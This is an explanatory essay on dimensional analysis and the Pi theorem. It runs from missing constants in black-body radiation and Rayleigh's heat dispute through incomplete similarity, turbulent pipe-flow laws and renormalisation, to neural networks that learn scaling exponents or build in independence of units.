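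$$t = \sqrt{\frac{r^3}{G m_2}}\;\varphi\!\left(\frac{m_1}{m_2}\right),$$

which agrees with the astronomers' rule that the square of the period grows as the cube of the distance.

Constants also complicate the step from passive to active changes. Jalloh (2023), in *The Π-Theorem as a Guide to Quantity Symmetries*, discusses a projectile that leaves a planet of mass *M* and radius *R* just above the escape speed, $\sqrt{2GM/R}$. If every mass doubled, the escape speed would rise by 41%, and a projectile launched at the original speed would fall back. Halving the unit of mass also doubles the number for every mass, but it doesn't affect the projectile because it halves the number for *G* too. To copy this change of units physically, we would have to double every mass and halve *G* itself, which would keep the dimensionless number $2GM/(Rv^2)$ the same. We can't change *G*, but we can compare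 the planet with another that has twice the mass and twice the radius. At the same launch speed, the dimensionless number is the same for both planets, so a projectile that escapes the first would also escape the second.

Philosophers use this example to argue about whether objects have absolute masses or only mass ratios are fundamental. Doubling every mass visibly changes what happens to the projectile, which seems to favour absolute masses. Jalloh replies that nothing visible changes if *G* is halved at the same time. A defender of absolute masses can reject this reply only by holding that the constants of nature could not have had other values.

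In the orbit problem, the missing constant was easy to notice because the dimensions could not balance without it. Bridgman worried that someone might leave out a constant whose absence was less obvious, and learn of the mistake only when "a Quebec bridge falls down".

### Black-body radiation

Something like this did happen in physics, though without a bridge. A *black body* absorbs all the light that falls on it, and the spectrum of its own glow depends only on its temperature. Let *B* be the intensity of this glow at wavelength $\lambda$, for each unit of wavelength. Villar and colleagues try to derive it from the wavelength, the temperature *T*, the speed of light *c* and Boltzmann's constant *k*, which relates temperature to energy. The last column is for a constant that we leave out at first:

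| | *B* | $\lambda$ | *T* | *c* | *k* | *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| length | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| time | −3 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| temperature | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The four inputs $\lambda$, *T*, *c* and *k* have four independent dimensions, so we can't make a dimensionless number from them. Only one product of their powers has the dimension of *B*, and the result is

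$$B = C\,\frac{c\,k\,T}{\lambda^4}.$$

With *C* = 2, this is the Rayleigh–Jeans law, which nineteenth-century physics also predicts. It fits measurements well at long wavelengths but badly at short ones. For a body as hot as the Sun's surface, about 5,800 kelvins, the predicted intensity is about 0.1% too high at a wavelength of 1 millimetre, but about 29 times the true value at 500 nanometres, which is blue-green light. The law also implies that a black wall at room temperature would shine about one and a half times as brightly at 500 nanometres as the Sun's surface actually does. At still shorter wavelengths, the predicted intensity grows without limit.

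All the dimensions balance, so the calculation gives no warning that anything is missing. Around 1900, Max Planck found that he could explain the measurements only by adding a new constant, *h*, with the dimension of energy multiplied by time. The five inputs still have only four independent dimensions, so there is now one dimensionless number, and the Pi theorem gives

$$B = \frac{c\,k\,T}{\lambda^4}\; G\!\left(\frac{hc}{\lambda k T}\right).$$

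Planck's law is the case $G(x) = 2x/(e^x - 1)$. For long wavelengths, *x* is small and *G* is close to 2, which gives the Rayleigh–Jeans law again. Adding *h* to the list allows Planck's law, but it also allows infinitely many other laws, and we can't use units to choose between them.

Reproducibility would not have exposed the missing constant either, since black bodies at the same temperature all have the same spectrum. A better test is to calculate $B\lambda^4/(ckT)$ from measurements, which should always give 2 if the Rayleigh–Jeans law is right. The measured values vary, but only with the product $\lambda T$. A dimensionless quantity can't depend on $\lambda T$ alone unless some constant cancels its units, and no combination of *c* and *k* has the dimension of length times temperature. So the data show that a constant is missing, and they limit what its dimensions can be. Planck's constant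 fits, because $hc/k$ is 0.0144 metre-kelvins. A person still has to notice this. Villar and colleagues acknowledge that their learning method, which works only with the inputs it receives, can't discover missing constants.

### Is temperature a kind of energy?

Leaving out a constant is sometimes the right thing to do, as a dispute of 1915 showed. In the article that began with his complaint, Rayleigh asked how fast a hot solid loses heat to a cooler stream of fluid. He assumed that the rate *q* depends on the solid's size *a*, the speed *v* of the stream, the temperature difference $\theta$, the fluid's heat capacity per unit volume *s*, and its thermal conductivity $\kappa$. He treated heat and temperature as base dimensions of their own. The Russian scientist D. Riabouchinsky objected, in a reply of three sentences, that heat is energy and that we can define temperature as the average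 kinetic energy of molecules:

| | Rayleigh | Riabouchinsky |
|---|---|---|
| *q* | heat / time | energy / time |
| *a* | length | length |
| *v* | length / time | length / time |
| $\theta$ | temperature | energy |
| *s* | heat / (length³ × temperature) | 1 / length³ |
| $\kappa$ | heat / (length × time × temperature) | 1 / (length × time) |

Rayleigh has six variables and four independent dimensions, which leaves two dimensionless numbers. Riabouchinsky has only three independent dimensions, which leaves three. Their results are

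$$q = \kappa a \theta\; F\!\left(\frac{a v s}{\kappa}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q = \kappa a \theta\; F\!\left(\frac{v}{\kappa a^2},\; s a^3\right).$$

Rayleigh's formula is much more informative. It implies that doubling the speed of the stream has the same effect as doubling the fluid's heat capacity, and it lets an experimenter measure the unknown function with a single series of runs. Riabouchinsky's formula does neither. Rayleigh replied that it would be a paradox if knowing more about the nature of heat "put us in a worse position than before". He suspected that the usual equations for heat conduction contained information that Riabouchinsky had ignored, but he didn't say what it was.

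Lange (2009), in *Dimensional Explanations*, argues that Rayleigh was essentially right. Rayleigh's extra information was that the heat loss does not depend on the conversion rate between temperature and mechanical energy. We can check this by adding Boltzmann's constant to his list of variables. The list then has one more variable but no new independent dimension, so we get three dimensionless numbers, as Riabouchinsky did. Riabouchinsky measured temperature as energy, which in effect set Boltzmann's constant to 1, so his answer could depend on the constant even though it did not appear in the formula. Both calculations are correct for their own lists of variables.

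With Boltzmann's constant written out, the third dimensionless number is $sa^3/k$, which is the number of molecules in a volume $a^3$ of the fluid multiplied by a modest factor (about nine for water). For a solid one centimetre across in water, $sa^3/k$ is about 3 × 10²³. Rayleigh's assumption is therefore, in effect, that the fluid is continuous and the number of molecules doesn't matter. That is safe for a wire in a stream of water, but not for a satellite in the thin upper atmosphere.

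Temperature can have its own dimension if no conversion between heat and mechanical energy affects the answer. Rayleigh's fluid can't be compressed and has no viscosity, so neither compression nor friction heats it, and it does no work by pushing on anything. Around a very fast aircraft, compression and friction heat the air, so we would have to include the conversion factor. Rayleigh admitted that ignoring viscosity was a serious departure from practice. When he added viscosity to the list, he got one more dimensionless number, which was roughly constant for any one gas.

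Lange finds the same pattern in a small sphere that sinks slowly through a thick liquid at a steady speed. If force is a base dimension separate from mass, length and time, dimensional analysis shows that the speed is $\rho g r^2/\eta$ times an unknown function of the ratio of the liquid's density to the sphere's, where $\rho$ is the sphere's density, *r* its radius and $\eta$ the liquid's viscosity. The usual three base dimensions are not enough to derive this result. Force can be treated as a separate dimension here because the forces on the sphere balance and any acceleration is negligible, so the constant that relates force to mass times acceleration has no effect. Villar and colleagues make a similar choice in a model of desert vegetation. They measure rainwater in litres and distances along the ground in metres, and keep the two units independent because the model never converts one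 into the other.

### Are dimensions a convention?

The heat problem makes it look as if we can choose our base dimensions as we like. Bridgman and another American physicist, Richard Tolman, began arguing about this at around the same time. Jalloh's history traces the argument to Tolman's 1914 *principle of similitude*, which says that a miniature universe exactly similar to ours could be built from the same basic ingredients. Tolman kept the speed of light and the charge of the electron fixed and worked out how everything else would have to change. In a universe half the size, for example, temperatures would be twice as high and the energy density of radiation sixteen times as high. He correctly concluded that the energy density is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature.

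This principle goes well beyond independence of units, because it is a claim about physically changing the universe, not just the units. It also conflicts with Newton's theory of gravity, as Buckingham objected, because the half-sized universe would need a gravitational constant a quarter as large as ours. Bridgman showed in 1916 that Tolman's method works only when the constants in the problem happen to keep their values in the miniature universe. For radiation these are *c*, *h* and *k*, and if we list all three, ordinary dimensional analysis also gives the fourth power.

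Tolman gave up defending the principle, but by 1917 he held a broader view, that the dimensions of a quantity partly describe its physical nature and that the base dimensions correspond to five kinds of thing: space, time, matter, electricity and entropy. Bridgman thought the choice of base dimensions was a convention. We could make force a base dimension, and Newton's second law would then contain a constant, *F* = *kma*. We usually define force as mass times acceleration only because we use that law so often.

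Bridgman seems to be right that we can choose *which* dimensions are basic. If we replace mass by force, each row of the new dimensional matrix is a linear combination of the old rows. The rank stays the same, and so do the dimensionless numbers. If we add force and keep mass, we also have to add the constant *k*. We then have one more dimension and one more variable, so the number of dimensionless groups doesn't change.

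But Tolman had a good argument that the *number* of base dimensions is not arbitrary. If we treat length and time as the same dimension, speeds have no units. Dimensional analysis can then no longer show that the force needed to keep a body moving in a circle is proportional to the square of its speed, because the units would balance with any other power too. Jalloh gives a similar example, in which we use *G* to express mass in terms of length and time, and dimensional analysis can no longer rule out that a pendulum's period depends on its mass. He proposes a compromise called *functionalism*, in which nature determines how many base dimensions there are and we choose which ones to use.

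This fits the examples better than either of the older views, but the right number of dimensions seems to depend on the problem. We can justify separate dimensions for heat and temperature in Rayleigh's wire problem, but not in a steam engine, which turns heat into work, unless we also include the conversion factor. The number may therefore reflect which conversions matter in the system rather than how many fundamental kinds of quantity the world contains, a view Bridgman could probably accept.

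### Do dimensional arguments explain anything?

Lange thinks that dimensional analysis can sometimes explain a result better than the underlying laws do, although most physicists treat it as a shortcut to results that the laws explain. The period of a planet in a circular orbit grows as $r^{3/2}$, where *r* is its distance from the star, and we can derive this from Newton's laws of motion and gravity. Suppose gravity had instead been proportional to the square of each mass. The constant *G* would then have had a different mass dimension but the same length and time dimensions, so the period would still have grown as $r^{3/2}$. The dimensional argument never uses the way gravity depends on mass, whereas the derivation from Newton's laws does use it and so doesn't show that it is irrelevant here.

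Lange also compares sound in a fluid with a wave on a stretched string. The speed of sound is the square root of the fluid's resistance to compression divided by its density. The speed on the string is the square root of the tension divided by the mass per unit length. The dimensional matrices for the two cases have identical rows for mass and time, and those rows are enough to produce the square root in both formulas. Physicists derive the formulas from quite different pictures of the motion, which makes their similarity look like a coincidence.

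One objection is that dimensional arguments leave out the numerical constants. Lange replies that an argument can explain why a period grows as $r^{3/2}$ without explaining the factor of $2\pi$. A more serious objection is that Newton's laws explain both the $r^{3/2}$ rule and why the list of variables is complete, so the list explains nothing by itself. Lange answers that completeness is a more general fact than Newton's laws, since it would also hold under the altered law of gravity, and that the rule depends on this general fact. This is persuasive as an account of which features of gravity matter, but it doesn't make the list easier to find, because we usually know that the list is complete only from the detailed laws or from experiments.

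## When do units leave the formula undetermined?

When several dimensionless numbers remain, as for the rough pipe, the Pi theorem leaves a lot to measure. It can also be impossible to match all of them at once in a small model. One remedy is to ignore any dimensionless number that is very large or very small. This worked for Taylor's blast wave, but it often fails.

### A model ship

A moving ship loses energy by making waves and by friction with the water. Gravity governs the waves and viscosity the friction, so for a ship of length *L* at speed *v* there are two dimensionless numbers:

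$$\mathrm{Fr} = \frac{v}{\sqrt{gL}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Re} = \frac{vL}{\nu}.$$

The first is the *Froude number*, which compares the ship's speed with the speed of water waves about as long as the ship. The second is the Reynolds number, where $\nu$ is the viscosity divided by the density. Sanfins, Ramos and Naiff (2024) point out in *Similarity Learning with neural networks* that an exact model test has to keep every dimensionless number the same.

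Suppose the ship is 150 metres long and travels at 10 metres per second, and we tow a 1:25 model in the same water. Matching the Froude number requires towing the model at 2 metres per second, one fifth of the ship's speed, since $\sqrt{25} = 5$. Matching the Reynolds number requires 250 metres per second, 25 times the ship's speed. To match both at once, we would need a liquid with 1/125 of water's $\nu$, and even mercury has about 1/9.

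Towing tanks match the Froude number but not the Reynolds number, which is about 12 million for this model and 1.5 billion for the ship. Even at such large values, the Reynolds number still affects friction. By the standard formula that towing tanks adopted in 1957, the friction coefficient (the friction force divided by $\tfrac12\rho v^2$ and the wetted area) is about 0.0029 for the model and 0.0015 for the ship. Engineers therefore subtract the model's calculated friction from its measured drag, scale up the rest, and add the ship's calculated friction. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how accurate the friction formula is at Reynolds numbers that the model never reaches.

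### Complete and incomplete similarity

The slow sphere is the simplest example of why a tiny number can matter. By Stokes's formula, the function *f* in its drag law is $3\pi/\mathrm{Re}$, which is about 9,400 at a Reynolds number of 0.001 and ten times larger at 0.0001. Because *f* keeps growing as the Reynolds number approaches zero, we can't replace it with a constant. Taylor could ignore the outside pressure in the blast wave because the unknown function there has a finite limit as $p_0R^3/E$ goes to zero.

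The Russian scientist Grigory Barenblatt made this distinction precise. Suppose the Pi theorem gives $\Pi = \Phi(\Pi_1, \Pi_2)$, and $\Pi_2$ becomes very large or very small while $\Pi_1$ stays fixed. *Complete similarity* means that $\Phi$ quickly approaches a finite, nonzero limit, so that

$$\Pi \approx \Phi_0(\Pi_1).$$

*Incomplete similarity* means that there is no such limit, but for some constants *a* and *b*,

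$$\Pi \approx \Pi_2^{\,a}\; \Phi_1\!\left(\Pi_1 \Pi_2^{\,b}\right).$$

With either kind of similarity, an unknown function of two arguments becomes a function of one. But under incomplete similarity, $\Pi_2$ stays in the formula however extreme it gets. Units can't determine *a* and *b*, because $\Pi_2$ has no units and raising it to any power leaves the formula's units unchanged. A function may also have neither kind of similarity, and then we can't simplify it this way.

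The classification depends partly on how we describe the problem. Sanfins and colleagues show this for non-turbulent flow between two plates. If we divide the speed at each point by the average speed, the result depends only on the relative distance from the wall, not on the Reynolds number. If we instead build the dimensionless numbers from the pressure gradient that drives the flow, the same solution has incomplete similarity with *a* = 1 and *b* = −1. Similarly, the slow sphere's exponent of −1 seems to come from outside dimensional analysis when the list of variables includes the fluid's density, but if we know that density has no effect and remove it, units alone give $F = C\mu vD$.

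Rough pipes are a harder case. In the early 1930s Johann Nikuradse measured the friction in pipes lined with sand grains of various sizes. In 2006 the physicist Nigel Goldenfeld showed that Nikuradse's values of the friction factor *f*, a dimensionless form of the pressure drop, fall close to a single curve of the form

$$f = \mathrm{Re}^{-1/4}\; \Phi_1\!\left(\frac{e}{D}\,\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}\right).$$

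This formula combines two older empirical rules. When the argument of $\Phi_1$ is small, $\Phi_1$ is roughly constant and *f* falls as $\mathrm{Re}^{-1/4}$, which Heinrich Blasius had found for smooth pipes. When the argument is large, $\Phi_1$ grows as the cube root of the argument. The powers of the Reynolds number then cancel and *f* is proportional to $(e/D)^{1/3}$, which is Strickler's law for very rough pipes. The formula also gives predictions that don't follow from the Pi theorem. For example, if we double the speed and use grains 0.59 times as large in the same pipe, the friction factor should fall by 16%.

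### An explosion and an implosion

Taylor's shock wave expands as $t^{2/5}$, and the exponent follows from the units of energy and density. In 1942 Gottfried Guderley studied a strong spherical shock that instead converges on a point through cold, uniform gas. Near the end, its radius is proportional to $t^\alpha$, where $t$ is now the time left before the shock reaches the centre. For a gas with $\gamma = 1.4$, $\alpha$ is about 0.717.

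Units give the exponent for the explosion but not for the implosion, because only the explosion has a constant energy. The gas near a shock of radius *R* has an energy of roughly $\rho (dR/dt)^2R^3$. If *R* is proportional to $t^\alpha$, this energy is proportional to $R^{5-2/\alpha}$. For the explosion, $\alpha = 2/5$, so the power is zero and the energy stays constant. For the implosion, $\alpha = 0.717$ and the power is about 2.2, so the energy near the shock falls by a factor of 4.6 each time the radius halves. Most of it stays behind in the gas further out. The shock still gets stronger, because the volume shrinks by a factor of eight and the energy per unit volume rises. Without a fixed energy to set the exponent, the formula has to refer to how the implosion began. It becomes $R = R_0(t/t_0)^\alpha$, where $R_0$ is the radius at some early moment $t_0$. The ratio $t/t_0$ goes to zero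 but never drops out of the formula, so the similarity is incomplete.

Like Taylor, Guderley reduced the gas equations to a single variable, but his reduced equations contain $\alpha$ as an unknown. We again start from the values at the shock and work outwards. Some distance behind the shock is the *sonic point*, beyond which sound waves can't catch up with the shock. The equations divide by zero there, and for most values of $\alpha$ the solution breaks down. *Nonlinear stability of the Guderley imploding shock wave in radial symmetry* (2026) explains that the exponent $\alpha$ is determined by requiring the solution to pass smoothly through the sonic point. In practice, people guess a value, calculate the flow and adjust the guess until the solution gets through. Barenblatt called this a *nonlinear eigenvalue problem*. It resembles finding the notes of a stretched string, which can vibrate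 steadily only at certain frequencies. According to *Classical Euler flows generate the strong Guderley imploding shock wave* (2025), the right value is typically unique, and Guderley's solution was the first known of its kind.

For the blast wave, changing the gas's $\gamma$ changes the constant *C* but leaves the exponent at 2/5. For the implosion, it changes the exponent itself, which is about 0.688 when $\gamma = 5/3$. *Solutions of the imploding shock problem in a medium with varying density* (2021) calculates exponents for many values of $\gamma$, for spherical and cylindrical shocks, and for gas whose density varies with distance from the centre.

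### Logarithm or power law?

Guderley's equations determine which kind of similarity applies. But nobody can solve the equations for turbulent flow in general, and researchers have argued for decades about the average speed *U* of a fluid at a distance *y* from the wall of a smooth pipe.

The stress $\tau$ that the fluid exerts on the wall gives a natural speed, $u_\tau = \sqrt{\tau/\rho}$. We can then write the speed as $U^+ = U/u_\tau$ and the distance as $y^+ = yu_\tau/\nu$. As *Spectral derivation of the classic laws of wall-bounded turbulent flows* sets out, the Pi theorem gives

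$$\frac{y}{u_\tau}\frac{dU}{dy} = F\!\left(\frac{y}{R},\; y^+\right),$$

where *R* is the pipe's radius. Now consider a region close to the wall compared with the radius, but far outside the thin layer where viscosity dominates. There *y*/*R* is small and $y^+$ is large. If similarity is complete in both, *F* is a constant, usually written $1/\kappa$, and integrating gives the *logarithmic law*:

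$$U^+ = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln y^+ + B.$$

Textbooks taught this law for most of the twentieth century. Barenblatt proposed that the similarity is incomplete, so that viscosity and the size of the pipe never quite stop mattering. He and two colleagues fitted Nikuradse's smooth-pipe data with

$$U^+ = \left(\frac{\ln \mathrm{Re}}{\sqrt3} + \frac52\right)(y^+)^{3/(2\ln \mathrm{Re})}.$$

The two laws are hard to tell apart. At a Reynolds number of one million and $y^+ = 1{,}000$, Barenblatt's formula gives 22.2, and a logarithmic law fitted to later data gives 22.0. The curves should eventually separate. According to *The persistence of viscous effects in the overlap region*, Barenblatt's curve is steeper than the usual logarithmic law by a factor of $\sqrt e$, or about 1.65, in part of the flow at very high Reynolds numbers.

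Zagarola, Perry and Smits (1997), in *Log laws or power laws*, tested both with Princeton's SuperPipe, which reached high Reynolds numbers by using air at up to 187 atmospheres. They measured 26 velocity profiles at Reynolds numbers from 31,000 to 35 million, with an uncertainty of 0.57% in the speed. From $y^+ = 500$ out to a tenth of the radius, a logarithmic law with $\kappa = 0.436$ matched the data to within 0.68%. Closer to the wall, a power law with a fixed exponent of 0.137 did about as well. Barenblatt's formula fitted poorly. Even after they refitted its constants to their own data, more than 5% of the points were off by 1% to 2.2%, and the errors varied systematically with the Reynolds number. The comparison slightly favors the logarithmic law, because it had to cover only 10% of the radius and Barenblatt's formula had to cover 85%. But some of the systematic errors occurred near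 the wall, where both sides claimed to have the right law.

In *Analysis of Experimental Investigations of Self-Similar Intermediate Structures in Zero-Pressure Boundary Layers*, Barenblatt, Chorin and Prostokishin replied that the SuperPipe's walls were rough enough to affect the data above a Reynolds number of one million. They also objected that good experiments keep giving different values of $\kappa$ and *B*, which are supposed to be universal. They then reanalysed 70 profiles that a Stockholm group had measured in air flowing over a flat plate and had taken as support for the logarithmic law. With both axes logarithmic, each profile contained a straight section near the wall, and its slope fell as the Reynolds number rose.

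A plate has no diameter, so they had to infer an effective Reynolds number for each run. They calculated its logarithm once from the height of the line and once from its slope, and at the higher speeds the two results agreed to within 3%. This is a real test because one unknown had to satisfy two equations, but it is a fairly weak one because a 3% error in a logarithm of about 11 changes the Reynolds number by around 40%. *Comment on "A note on the intermediate region"* (2000) took data that Barenblatt's group had used, plotted them with only one logarithmic axis, and found that the logarithmic law described them better. Buschmann and Gad-el-Hak (2003), in *Debate Concerning the Mean-Velocity Profile of a Turbulent Boundary Layer*, complained that advocates of both laws typically relied on selected data sets.

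More recent computer simulations avoid the question of how well the pipe was polished, and they mostly favour the logarithmic law. *On the streamwise velocity variance in the near-wall region of turbulent flows* (2024) reports the beginnings of a true logarithmic layer at its highest Reynolds number, from $y^+$ of about 500 to a fifth of the radius. The layer's lower limit agrees with the SuperPipe's, but $\kappa$ is about 0.38. *Reconsiderations about inner layer of wall-bounded flows* (2025) rejects a common derivation of the logarithmic law, which assumes a layer of constant stress, and adds a term proportional to the distance from the wall. So similarity is probably complete in the limit, but real flows approach the limit so slowly that a power law can fit them well over a wide range. Dimensional analysis could not have decided between the two formulas, since both are correct in any units.

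### Why a starting size may never be forgotten

*Renormalisation*, a method from physics, explains how exponents like these can arise. Barenblatt's example is a model of fluid seeping through a porous material. In ordinary diffusion, a narrow bump spreads out, and once it is much wider than at the start, its original width no longer matters. The total amount is fixed, and dimensional analysis then shows that the height must fall as $t^{-1/2}$. In Barenblatt's version, diffusion is slightly faster, by a factor of $1+\varepsilon$, wherever the quantity is falling, so the total is no longer conserved.

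Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. After the early stages, the bump has nearly the same shape at all times, so it loses the same fraction of its total, about 1.7%, each time its age doubles. To know how much is left, we need to know how many doublings there have been since the bump had its original width. This number keeps growing, so the original width always matters. Losing a fixed fraction per doubling gives a power of time. For small $\varepsilon$ the total falls as $t^{-\alpha}$, with

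$$\alpha \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2\pi e}} \approx 0.24\,\varepsilon,$$

a value that *A Geometrical Formulation of the Renormalization Group Method for Global Analysis II* derives. The height therefore falls as $t^{-(1/2+\alpha)}$.

A direct calculation that treats $\varepsilon$ as a small correction misses this. It gives a correction proportional to $\varepsilon \ln(t/t_0)$, where $t_0$ depends on the original width. *Predictive Renormalization-Group Theory of Universality Classes in Nonlinear Systems* (2026) explains that this logarithm eventually becomes too large for the approximation to hold. Renormalisation applies the correction over a short interval, where it is small, treats the slightly reduced bump as a new starting point, and repeats. Multiplying the effects of these steps gives a power law. The exponent is only as accurate as the correction in each step. In *Self-consistent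 expansion and field-theoretic renormalization group for a singular nonlinear diffusion equation*, Zhu and Goldenfeld (2024) obtained a more accurate exponent for large $\varepsilon$ by starting from a better approximation.

Physicists developed these ideas largely for magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism, and Goldenfeld found his formula for rough pipes by analogy with them. He took the exponents 1/4 and 3/4 from Andrei Kolmogorov's 1941 theory of turbulence, in which the energy of eddies of wavenumber *k* falls as $k^{-5/3}$. Units require that power if the size of the largest eddies has no effect. Their size has a slight effect, and the true exponent differs a little from 5/3. Goldenfeld (2023) recounts in *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* that two other physicists fitted Nikuradse's data better by including this difference. The correction they extracted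 agreed with direct measurements of velocity fluctuations. Nikuradse may therefore have measured this slight effect in 1933, using only the pressure drop along his pipes.

### Networks that learn the exponents

If no theory supplies the exponents, we can try to learn them from data. Watanabe, Ishii and colleagues (2024), in *Data-driven discovery of self-similarity using neural networks*, describe this as learning an additional symmetry, meaning that the law keeps its form under some rescalings that are not changes of units. Unlike independence of units, this symmetry needs experimental evidence.

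Two groups have built networks for this purpose. Both use logarithms, which turn a product of powers into a weighted sum, so training can learn the exponents as ordinary weights. Barenet, which Sanfins and colleagues named after Barenblatt, has two branches. One computes $\Pi_1\Pi_2^{\,b}$ and passes it to a standard network that learns the curve $\Phi_1$, while the other computes the factor $\Pi_2^{\,a}$. Watanabe's network combines all its inputs into a single weighted sum and passes only that sum to the later layers. If the network still predicts well, the output must depend on just one product of powers, and the weights give its exponents.

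Watanabe's team tested their network on a metal ball falling onto a soft silicone board. The depth of the dent depends on six other quantities, which gives four dimensionless numbers. Theory reduces these to a relation between two combinations of them. The researchers supplied one combination, from the theory of purely elastic impacts. The network had to find the other, which had two unknown exponents, one for the board's relative thickness and one for a number that contains the speed.

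| Network and data | Expected exponents | Learned exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Barenet, exact formula for smooth flow | 1, −1 | 0.97, −0.95 |
| Barenet, Nikuradse's rough pipes | −0.25, 0.75 | −0.22, 0.78 |
| Watanabe, 500 simulated impacts | 0, −0.5 | −0.0025, −0.5015 |
| Watanabe, 127 real impacts | 0, −0.5 | 0.43 ± 0.10, −0.46 ± 0.03 |

Barenet's result for the rough pipes is encouraging because it came from the data, without Kolmogorov's theory, but its small errors have consequences. If friction stops depending on the Reynolds number in very rough pipes, the learned exponents make it grow as the 0.28 power of the roughness, compared with 0.33 in Strickler's law. Barenet was also off by 3% to 5% on data from an exact formula, so measurement error can't be the reason there. In a test on simulated pastes, which flow only under enough stress, an exponent that should have been −2 came out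 between −1.97 and −2.26.

For the real impacts, Watanabe's network at first learned nothing new, because the depth of the dent appears in both combinations and the network could succeed by reproducing the one it already had. After the researchers added a penalty to prevent this, the exponent for speed came out about right, but the exponent for thickness was 0.43, when in theory it should be zero. A weaker penalty gave 0.44 ± 0.24, which is within two standard errors of zero. The researchers suspect that the stronger penalty makes the uncertainty look too small, and that differences in how the boards were coated may have affected the data. On simulated data with no such similarity, the network fitted badly or gave unstable exponents, so a user would have some warning.

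*AI Buckingham* (Cheng, Zhang and He, 2026), which presents its own system that also handles incomplete similarity, notes that both networks start from given dimensionless numbers and an assumed power-law form. The user of Watanabe's network must also supply one of the combinations and guess how many others there are. A network can be trained on the governing equation instead of measurements. *Going with the Flow* (2025) trained one to satisfy an equation for flow through a porous material, and the exponent it found agreed closely with the theoretical value of about 0.856.

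Neither Barenet nor Watanabe's network could easily settle the argument about smooth pipes. Watanabe's network assumes constant exponents, but Barenblatt's exponent changes with the Reynolds number. Barenet assumes that one law holds over the whole range of the data, but the logarithmic law is supposed to hold only in a layer whose limits are disputed.

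## How is independence of units built into a learned model, and does prediction improve?

The networks at the end of the previous section needed someone to supply their dimensionless numbers. A computer can also work out these numbers from a list of units, and almost any learning method can then use them as inputs. Villar and colleagues developed this into a general procedure for making a model exactly units-equivariant.

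This does not always make the model's predictions more accurate. In published tests, dimensionless inputs have reduced the error by up to a factor of about forty, but sometimes they have made no difference or increased it. The effect depends largely on how the test cases differ from the training cases and on whether the list of inputs is complete.

### From a table of units to a prediction

Suppose a weight of mass *m* hangs at rest from a spring of stiffness *k* and natural length *L*, and we want a model to predict the energy stored in the spring. The acceleration of gravity, *g*, is the fourth input. We start by writing out the dimensional matrix, with an extra column for the energy:

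| | *m* | *k* | *L* | *g* | energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kilograms | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| metres | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| seconds | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Next we look for products of the inputs in which all units cancel. We could solve *Ac* = 0 for the first four columns, but standard numerical software returns solutions scaled to length 1. Here that gives exponents of 0.5 and −0.5, which is the square root of the number we want, and square roots cause trouble when an input can be negative. Villar and colleagues instead use the *Smith normal form*, which simplifies a matrix of whole numbers through steps that keep every entry whole. A typical step subtracts one column from another, which amounts to dividing one quantity by another:

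- Subtracting the *m* column from the *k* column leaves (0, 0, −2), the units of *k*/*m*.
- Subtracting the *L* column from the *g* column also leaves (0, 0, −2), the units of *g*/*L*.
- Subtracting the first of these results from the second leaves (0, 0, 0), so *g*/*L* divided by *k*/*m* has no units.

The only independent dimensionless number is therefore *mg*/(*kL*), since the four inputs have three independent dimensions. The weight stretches the spring by *mg*/*k*, so this number is the stretch as a fraction of the natural length. The Smith normal form ensures that any other dimensionless product with whole-number exponents is a whole-number power of this one. In larger problems, the Smith normal form gives several dimensionless numbers, and all the others are products of their whole-number powers.

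We now train the learning method on *mg*/(*kL*) alone, and it returns a number *h* without units. To turn *h* into an energy, we multiply it by a product of the inputs that has the units of energy, such as $kL^2$:

$$E = kL^2\; h\!\left(\frac{mg}{kL}\right).$$

A half-kilogram weight hangs from a spring 0.2 metres long with a stiffness of 49 newtons per metre, and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. Then *mg*/(*kL*) is 0.5 and $kL^2$ is 1.96 joules. The weight stretches the spring by 0.1 metres, which stores 0.245 joules, so the model should learn from this example that *h*(0.5) = 0.245/1.96 = 0.125. (The exact function is $h(x) = x^2/2$.) If we enter the same data in grams and centimetres, the model's input is still 0.5 and $kL^2$ becomes 1.96 × 10⁷ ergs, so the prediction is correct in the new units.

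Whole-number exponents are too strict for some outputs. In the table above, seconds appear only in even powers, so no product of whole-number powers of *m*, *k*, *L* and *g* is a time. To predict how long the weight takes to bounce, we would have to multiply by $\sqrt{m/k}$ or predict the square of the time instead. Villar and colleagues also needed a square root in one of their tests, where they divided a momentum by $\sqrt{mk}\,L$.

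### Why standardising the data is not enough

Most people who train neural networks already rescale their data. They usually *standardise* it, subtracting from each value the average of its column in the training data and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. *NORi* (2025), a model of mixing in the upper ocean that contains a neural network, standardises velocity, temperature and salinity so that its training can combine quantities with different units.

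Converting a whole column from metres to centimetres multiplies every value by 100, along with the average and the standard deviation, so the standardised values stay the same. A model trained on them therefore does not depend on which unit the dataset uses, as long as new data arrive in the same unit.

Independence of units requires more than this, because a physical law also holds if we use different units for each example. Suppose we describe the half-kilogram weight and its spring using 100 grams as the unit of mass. The mass becomes 5, the stiffness becomes 490, and the number for the energy becomes ten times as large. As with the drops of water earlier, the new numbers also describe a second system in ordinary units, a five-kilogram weight on a spring ten times as stiff, which must therefore store ten times the energy. A units-equivariant model that is right about the first system is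 also right about the second. A standardised model has to learn from examples how the two energies are related, and it may get this wrong for masses it was not trained on.

We can also explain the difference with the Pi theorem. Standardising removes the units from each input by using the average and spread of the training data. This adds typical values of mass, stiffness, length and gravity to the problem, as if they were constants of nature. We can then cancel the units of each input separately, so we still have four inputs instead of one.

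*Generalizable Physics-constrained Modeling using Learning and Inference assisted by Feature Space Engineering* (2021) recommends dividing inputs by another quantity from the same situation rather than scaling them by training-set statistics, because limited data may not cover the values that come up later. For example, turbulence mixes a fluid as if the fluid had extra viscosity. This extra viscosity could have almost any value, but its ratio to the fluid's ordinary viscosity is easier to compare between flows. *LaPON* (2025), a network for simulating fluids, has a layer that removes the units at its input and another that restores them at its output. In *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026) apply similar rules to the internal scales of language models, which have no physical units. They report roughly the usual accuracy and less sensitivity to the size of the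 training steps.

### Choices that units leave open

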